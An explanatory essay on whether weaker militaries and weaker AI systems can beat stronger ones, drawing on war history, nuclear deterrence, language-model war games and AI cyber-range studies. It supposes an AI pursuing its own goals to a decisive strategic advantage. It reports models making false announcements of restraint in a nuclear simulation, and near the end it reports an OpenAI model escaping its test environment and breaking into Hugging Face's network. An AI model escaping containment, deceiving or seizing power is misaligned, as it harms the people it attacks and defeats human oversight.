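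Boyd based the idea on air combat in Korea. According to the Hudson Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Future Warfare*, the Soviet-made MiG-15 could outclimb and outturn the American F-86, but the F-86 shot down 3.7 enemy aircraft for each one it lost. It credits the F-86's better radar and the clear view from its cockpit, which let pilots react sooner. The ratio is therefore evidence for the value of seeing better as much as thinking faster, and it also depends on the pilots' skill.

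In 1998, Arthur Cebrowski of the US Navy proposed doing the same for whole armies. He was inspired by Walmart, which shared sales data from its tills with suppliers so they could adjust deliveries quickly. Under his theory of network-centric warfare, an army that connected its sensors, commanders and weapons would decide faster than its enemy and win overwhelmingly.

The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq were a disappointing test. American headquarters in Kuwait and Qatar collected huge amounts of information from satellites, aircraft and troops, but neither the staff nor their software could make sense of it all. Much of it was repetitive, ambiguous or contradictory, which made it much harder to process than a shop's sales data.

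The army had improved the first step of Boyd's loop, observing, but not the second, making sense of what it observed. A more capable AI should be better at making sense of messy information, so this isn't a strong argument against one. The Hudson Institute thinks AI is starting to remove this bottleneck.

Faster decisions save much time only if deciding takes up a large share of the total response time. Suppose a missile crew needs ten seconds to respond to an attack and spends five of them deciding. An AI that decides instantly would halve the response time. If an armoured division needs one hour to decide and nine to move, an instant decision would save only 10%. Faster decisions should therefore matter most in air combat, missile defence and cyberattacks, and least in campaigns that depend on moving people and supplies.

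Speed can also make mistakes worse. In 2003, an American Patriot missile system misidentified a US Navy jet as an enemy. The operators had only seconds to decide and trusted the system, and its missile killed the pilot. A side that checks its targets will be slower but may lose fewer of its own aircraft.

### Nuclear weapons as an equaliser

A country with nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger one if enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, for example, but the United States is still limited in what it can force Russia to do. In a November 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed whether AI could end this protection.

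They describe three ways the stronger side could avoid retaliation: destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the launch order, or build defences good enough to stop the counterattack.

Finding all of the defender's nuclear weapons is very hard because some are on submarines. Radar barely works underwater, modern submarines are quieter than the ocean around them, and the search covers tens of millions of square miles. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors to detect faint traces of submarines, but the defender could respond with decoys and recorded submarine noises. The attacker has to find every submarine, because a single one may carry up to 200 warheads.

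Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| 95% | 40% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

Even a first strike with a 99% success rate would leave a one-in-ten chance of devastating retaliation. The attacker also couldn't be sure of its estimated success rate, because it can't test a first strike on the real target. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a president would accept an AI system's assurance that it had found every weapon.

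The launch networks may be a more promising target for AI. A bunker 700 metres underground is safe from most attacks, but its links to the weapons outside are partly digital. But a cyberattack on those links is also hard to test, and a rival that detects the preparations may put its forces on alert.

Short of war, it is unclear whether nuclear superiority helps. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that the country with the larger arsenal tends to win crises between nuclear powers. In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) corrected errors in his data and found his conclusion too confident and extremely sensitive to how the cases are classified. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends less on nuclear superiority than on which side cares more and will accept more risk.

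Nuclear weapons therefore help a weaker side avoid defeat, but they are much less useful for winning. They also deter only an opponent that fears retaliation. A government would fear losing its cities, but an AI acting for itself, with copies in many countries, might fear retaliation less.

### When victory on the battlefield isn't enough

Finally, Weisiger argues that defeating an army doesn't guarantee getting what one wants. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq, but it couldn't impose the governments it preferred. An AI could produce better propaganda, but Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade people to act against their core interests. People might resist even harder if they suspected that an AI had written the messages.

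This argument depends on what the stronger side wants. If it wants to run a country with a willing population, it needs cooperation, but it may not if it wants to remove an obstacle. Arreguín-Toft notes that guerrillas rely on the attacker to show some restraint, because they leave their families and farms within its reach. When Russia fought the peoples of the Caucasus from 1830 to 1859, it eventually cut down the forests that sheltered them and destroyed their mountain strongholds with artillery.

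The United States left Vietnam because its public had turned against the war. An AI fighting for its own goals might have no public to answer to and might not care what happened to the people it defeated. Much of the record of successful resistance since 1950 would then be a poor guide to the outcome.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead big enough to let one side take control of the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Others, including the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, have since written about a country gaining such an advantage through AI. On this view, a superior AI's main advantage would be that it didn't have to fight the kinds of war people already know, whereas Weisiger is asking how well it would fight them.

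A much more intelligent side could invent weapons that its opponent hadn't prepared for. This challenges Weisiger's claim about well-prepared defences, because defenders prepare for the weapons they know about. It also weakens the argument from unpredictability. Random play guarantees only the value of the game, and a new weapon can lower that value so far that being unpredictable won't save the weaker side. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an army under British command with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men.

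Weisiger replies that opponents find countermeasures, but whether that is enough depends on how fast each side works. Suppose the weaker side takes six months to counter a new weapon. If the stronger side develops one every year, it has an advantage only half the time. If it develops one every three months, it always has at least one weapon that its opponent can't yet counter, so the weaker side might eventually counter every weapon and still lose.

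A side that can choose when to fight doesn't have to gamble as much. If it isn't under pressure, it can turn down a plan with a 60% chance of success and wait for one with a 95% chance. In the meantime, it can practise in simulations and gather information. Waiting works best for a side whose lead is growing, since otherwise rivals may use the delay to catch up.

The stronger side could also avoid a fair contest by buying factories, gaining allies, or making its rivals depend on its software before they realised there was a conflict. Weisiger's point about supplies assumes that each side enters the war with the industry it already has, and an AI that had spent years building up resources might not face that limit. But buying and building on that scale is hard to hide, and a rival that noticed might attack early.

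The two views partly concern different gaps in capability. Weisiger compares a country that has artificial general intelligence with an advanced military without it, and points out that simpler AI could provide many of the same gains in speed. Past wars are reasonable evidence for a gap of that size, and they suggest that the stronger side would be favoured but could lose. Bostrom's argument depends on a much larger gap, perhaps like the one at Omdurman. There are few precedents for a gap that large in intelligence itself, so past wars can't settle whether he is right.

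Even a very large lead in intelligence has to become a lead in weapons before it can win a war. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI progress gives one country a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Covering the oceans with sensors would take time, and other countries would see it happening. A sudden improvement in analysing data that a country already collects might be invisible to its rivals, who might not know to move their missiles.

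## What happens when unequal AI systems meet in war games, combat and cyberspace?

Researchers can run the same simulated war many times with different AI models in command. Most of these contests have been short, and in some a generally weaker model came first. AI systems already fight outside simulations, mainly in cyber conflict.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games in total. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but these statements could be false. Some scenarios had a deadline and others were open-ended.

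| Model | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 won the most games, although it came out about seven months before the other two models and was probably the least capable overall. Each model played only 12 games, which is too few to support a ranking. If every game had been a coin toss, there would have been a 56% chance that at least one of the three won eight or more.

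Luck is a less convincing explanation for the effect of deadlines. Claude won all six of its open-ended games, which would have had only a 3% chance of happening if its eight wins had been spread at random across its 12 games. GPT-5.2 also escalated much further in games with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its highest level was typically 900 in those games and 175 in open-ended ones. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed.

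In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and acted on it, so its opponents came to treat escalation as safe. When it was losing and a deadline approached, it attacked opponents that had come to expect restraint. In one game, Claude had a commanding lead on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's caution as weakness, but GPT-5.2 then escalated and won.

The models could often predict each other well, but this didn't decide who won. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches even though its forecasts of its opponents' actions were off by an average of 97 points on the escalation scale, nearly as good as Claude's 85 and much better than Gemini's 149.

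The simulation seems to have rewarded willingness to escalate more than intelligence. As in the game of Chicken, a player that won't back down can beat a more capable one that will, and none of the models made even a symbolic concession in any game. Two of GPT-5.2's wins over Gemini would be disasters in reality, because they ended in all-out nuclear war after random accidents built into the simulation made GPT-5.2's already extreme choices worse. If GPT-5.2 had lost both games, its record in games with deadlines would have been 4–4.

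### Diplomacy, chess and poker

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power, negotiate with one another, and then reveal their moves at the same time. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested each language model in 20 games as France, always against the same opponents. Larger models scored higher on average, and the smallest, with 24 billion parameters, scored lowest. General capability therefore did predict the results over a wide range of models.

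The comparison between the two best models is less clear. OpenAI's o3 did better on most general tests than Kimi-K2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). When players could negotiate, o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2, a gap that could easily be chance. When they couldn't, it led by 3.1 points, a gap that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. Negotiation may have helped the weaker model keep up, but the reported statistics imply a margin of error of nearly five points for the games with negotiation, so o3's true lead in those games may have been just as large as in the others.

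A model trained for the game can do much better than its general ability suggests. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained to play Diplomacy without negotiation. It controlled one country, and copies of another program controlled the other six. A player no better than its opponents would win about one game in seven (14%). DipLLM won 22.3% (±0.2 points) against a range of programs, including Meta's Cicero, which played without the search it can use to improve its moves.

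Narrow programs have an even bigger advantage in simpler games. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) matched 11 language models against programs written to solve noughts and crosses, Connect Four and chess. The language models won no games. They lost every game of chess and Connect Four, and the best of them, o1-preview, drew 90% of its games of noughts and crosses. All of these models are old now.

Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, runs head-to-head contests between language models in its Game Arena. In the final of its first chess tournament, in August 2025, o3 beat Grok 4 by 4–0, although Grok 4 was newer and had done slightly better on several general tests. Two equal players who never drew would finish 4–0 one time in eight, so the match is weak evidence that o3 was better even at chess.

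Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced two more games, the party game Werewolf and two-player poker with no limit on bets. In an earlier poker contest, nine models each started with $100,000 and played 3,799 hands. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* reports that o3 finished $36,691 ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 $33,641 ahead and Grok $28,796 ahead, while Meta's Llama 4 lost everything.

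The records of online poker showed that this is too few hands to separate players of similar strength, so the contest can't show which of the top three models was best. Llama 4's heavy loss is better evidence that it was worse than those three, which fits its lower general capability.

An AI agent can compete by writing a program that plays for it. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked language models to write poker programs, gave them five rounds to improve the code, and had the programs compete at six-player tables. Claude Sonnet 4, which also won Payne's nuclear games, wrote the best program. A weaker agent that can write good software may be able to build a specialist program that plays better than either the agent or its stronger opponent would.

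### AI fighter pilots

In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air-combat tournament for AI pilots from eight teams. Heron Systems, a small company, beat the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin in the final. Its program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

The simulator gave the AI pilots their opponent's exact position and motion, even when the opponent was behind them, while the human pilot had to keep it in sight through a virtual-reality headset. As with AlphaStar's view of the whole map, some of the program's advantage over the human may have come from what it could observe. The AI pilots all had the same information when they fought each other. The tournament shows that a small team can beat a much richer one, but not how much general capability helps in a dogfight, because all the AI pilots were specialists.

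DARPA then tested AI in real aircraft. In September 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but didn't need to take over. In 2025, an AI system from the company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter, made by the Swedish manufacturer Saab, in long-range practice combat, where pilots rely on radar and other sensors instead of their eyes. Neither DARPA nor Saab announced win rates, so these flights don't show which side was stronger.

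### A small defender against a strong attacker

The clearest test of unequal AI systems in cyber conflict comes from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 attacked simulated networks while either a second copy of Opus or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers, defended them. Several of the researchers work for the security company Alias Robotics, which apparently made alias2-mini.

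In attacks on eight undefended networks, Opus captured 67 of 164 flags (marker files hidden on the target machines) and alias2-mini captured none. The table shows how many flags Opus captured in an hour from two of these networks against each defender.

| Network | What the defender protected | Opus defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | Nothing | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 6 machines | One machine | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
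| 6 machines | Every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | Nothing | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| 30 machines | One machine | 18 to 21 of 30 | 18 to 20 of 30 |
| 30 machines | Every machine | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The defender's access mattered far more than its capability. Protecting one machine hardly helped on the larger network, because Opus could use others like it. Even alias2-mini stopped the attack completely when it controlled every machine. The work was routine, and alias2-mini finished its first round in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for Opus.

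But on the larger network, the defenders succeeded by making every server unreachable, which would presumably have locked out the organisation's own staff too. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests between AI agents in which defenders patched their systems 54.3% of the time and attackers got in 28.3% of the time. But the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% if a defence counted only when the service stayed available, and to 15.2% if it counted only when no intruder got in. By either of these stricter standards, defenders and attackers did not differ significantly.

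Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two more realistic networks from a company that runs military and government exercises. The defenders started 30 minutes before the attacker and had a map of the network and all the administrators' passwords, while the attacker had to discover the layout. In one exercise, modelled on military intelligence, Opus captured all 16 machines when nobody defended them. It captured none against either defender, though alias2-mini relied on protections that were already in place.

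The other exercise used an ordinary company network, and the weaker defender failed. With Opus defending, the attacker took 45% fewer machines and progressed at a third of the speed. The small model detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus, but it left the passwords unchanged and locked itself out of a system. Against the small model, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. So a large information advantage was enough for routine work, but not when the defender also had to make good decisions during the attack.

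Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues seem to have run each defended set-up only once, which is a serious weakness. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which each model attempted the same attack 100 times, with success rates ranging from 25% to 85%. With one attempt each, even the best and worst models would get the same result about a third of the time. For two models with success rates of 50% and 60%, the weaker one would succeed while the stronger one failed in one comparison out of five. The results for the complete defences are more convincing, because Opus captured nothing in any of those runs.

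### Trained specialists on small and large networks

Specialised attackers can also beat more general ones, but only up to a point. *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh and Sinha, 2026) tested attacking agents on simulated networks, comparing those that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) with those that used language models, which have much broader knowledge. The table shows how often each kind succeeded.

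| Network | Trained specialist | Best language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE-4, a compact network | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| 100 machines | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,010 machines | 0% | 55.0% |

The specialist did well where it received frequent feedback during training. On the largest network, it got into machines but never gained the control it needed to go further. On the compact network, the language models often gained control but rarely used it to cause disruption. A weaker agent that specialises may therefore do better in a small contest than in a large one with many steps.

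### Cheap models and unfixed flaws

Outside these tests, many attackers now use AI that is clearly weaker than the best available. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability in October 2026. In May, it had put the gap in general capability at four months. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest American closed models.

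Yet in November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says the agency linked the falling cost of attacks to cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models. The attackers exploited known kinds of weakness, but their software worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and could run on a large scale for little money.

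A weaker model is often good enough because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while the defender has to find and fix nearly all of them. Suppose a network has 200 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the defender has the same chance of fixing each one, independent of the others. The table shows the chance of a break-in by an attacker that finds every remaining flaw and by one that has a 50% chance of finding each.

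| Defender's chance of fixing each flaw | Attacker that finds every remaining flaw | Attacker that finds half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 87% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 18% | 10% |

The weaker attacker does as well as the stronger one against a careless defender. Their difference in ability matters only once the defender has fixed nearly every weakness, and by then both attackers usually fail.

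Weaker models can also make up for a lower success rate by trying more often. In tests on simulated networks by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), an attempt cost about $85 with a Claude Opus model and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek. If Opus succeeded half the time, DeepSeek would need only about a 1% chance per attempt to match it. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the defender doesn't react to the failures. But AI-driven attacks are easy to detect, according to the NCSC, so an alert defender could stop them long before the 71st attempt.

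### Why defenders are slower

Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can hand more of their work to AI than defenders can. An attack either works or doesn't, which gives an automated system a clear signal of success. Defenders rarely get one. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect. For this reason, Chismon thinks a person still has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A company may therefore act more slowly than its attackers even if it has the better model.

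AI has made finding and fixing software flaws much faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that some companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, received more than a thousand fixes in one month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. The later warning about AI-driven attacks is consistent with this, because those attackers were mostly using old weaknesses.

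A weaker model may be able to attack users even after developers have fixed a flaw, because a fix protects users only once they have installed it. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Each attack cost about $1,000.

Defenders don't always need the strongest model either. In a 2026 UK government trial, many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code for flaws when people gave them well-defined tasks. How a team used its model mattered more than which model it chose.

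The NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The victims were mostly organisations that had not fixed known weaknesses. The rise in attacks is therefore good evidence that weak AI can beat slow defenders, but not that it can beat stronger AI.

### Harder targets

The strength of the attacking model matters much more when a network has no easy way in. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models succeeded in every run they completed, with their safeguards against misuse switched off. The weaker GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

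This compares attackers with each other, not with a defending AI. It suggests that good security practice can shut out weaker attackers without stopping the strongest ones. In the table of 200 flaws, an attacker with half the ability still had more than half its rival's chance of getting in. On Zero Energy, the weaker model never succeeded, probably because a break-in there takes many difficult steps in a row.

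In at least one real case, a weaker model has helped defend against a stronger one. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the model discovered new vulnerabilities without human help. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The stronger model had already got in, but the people using GLM-5.2 knew their own network and could change it.
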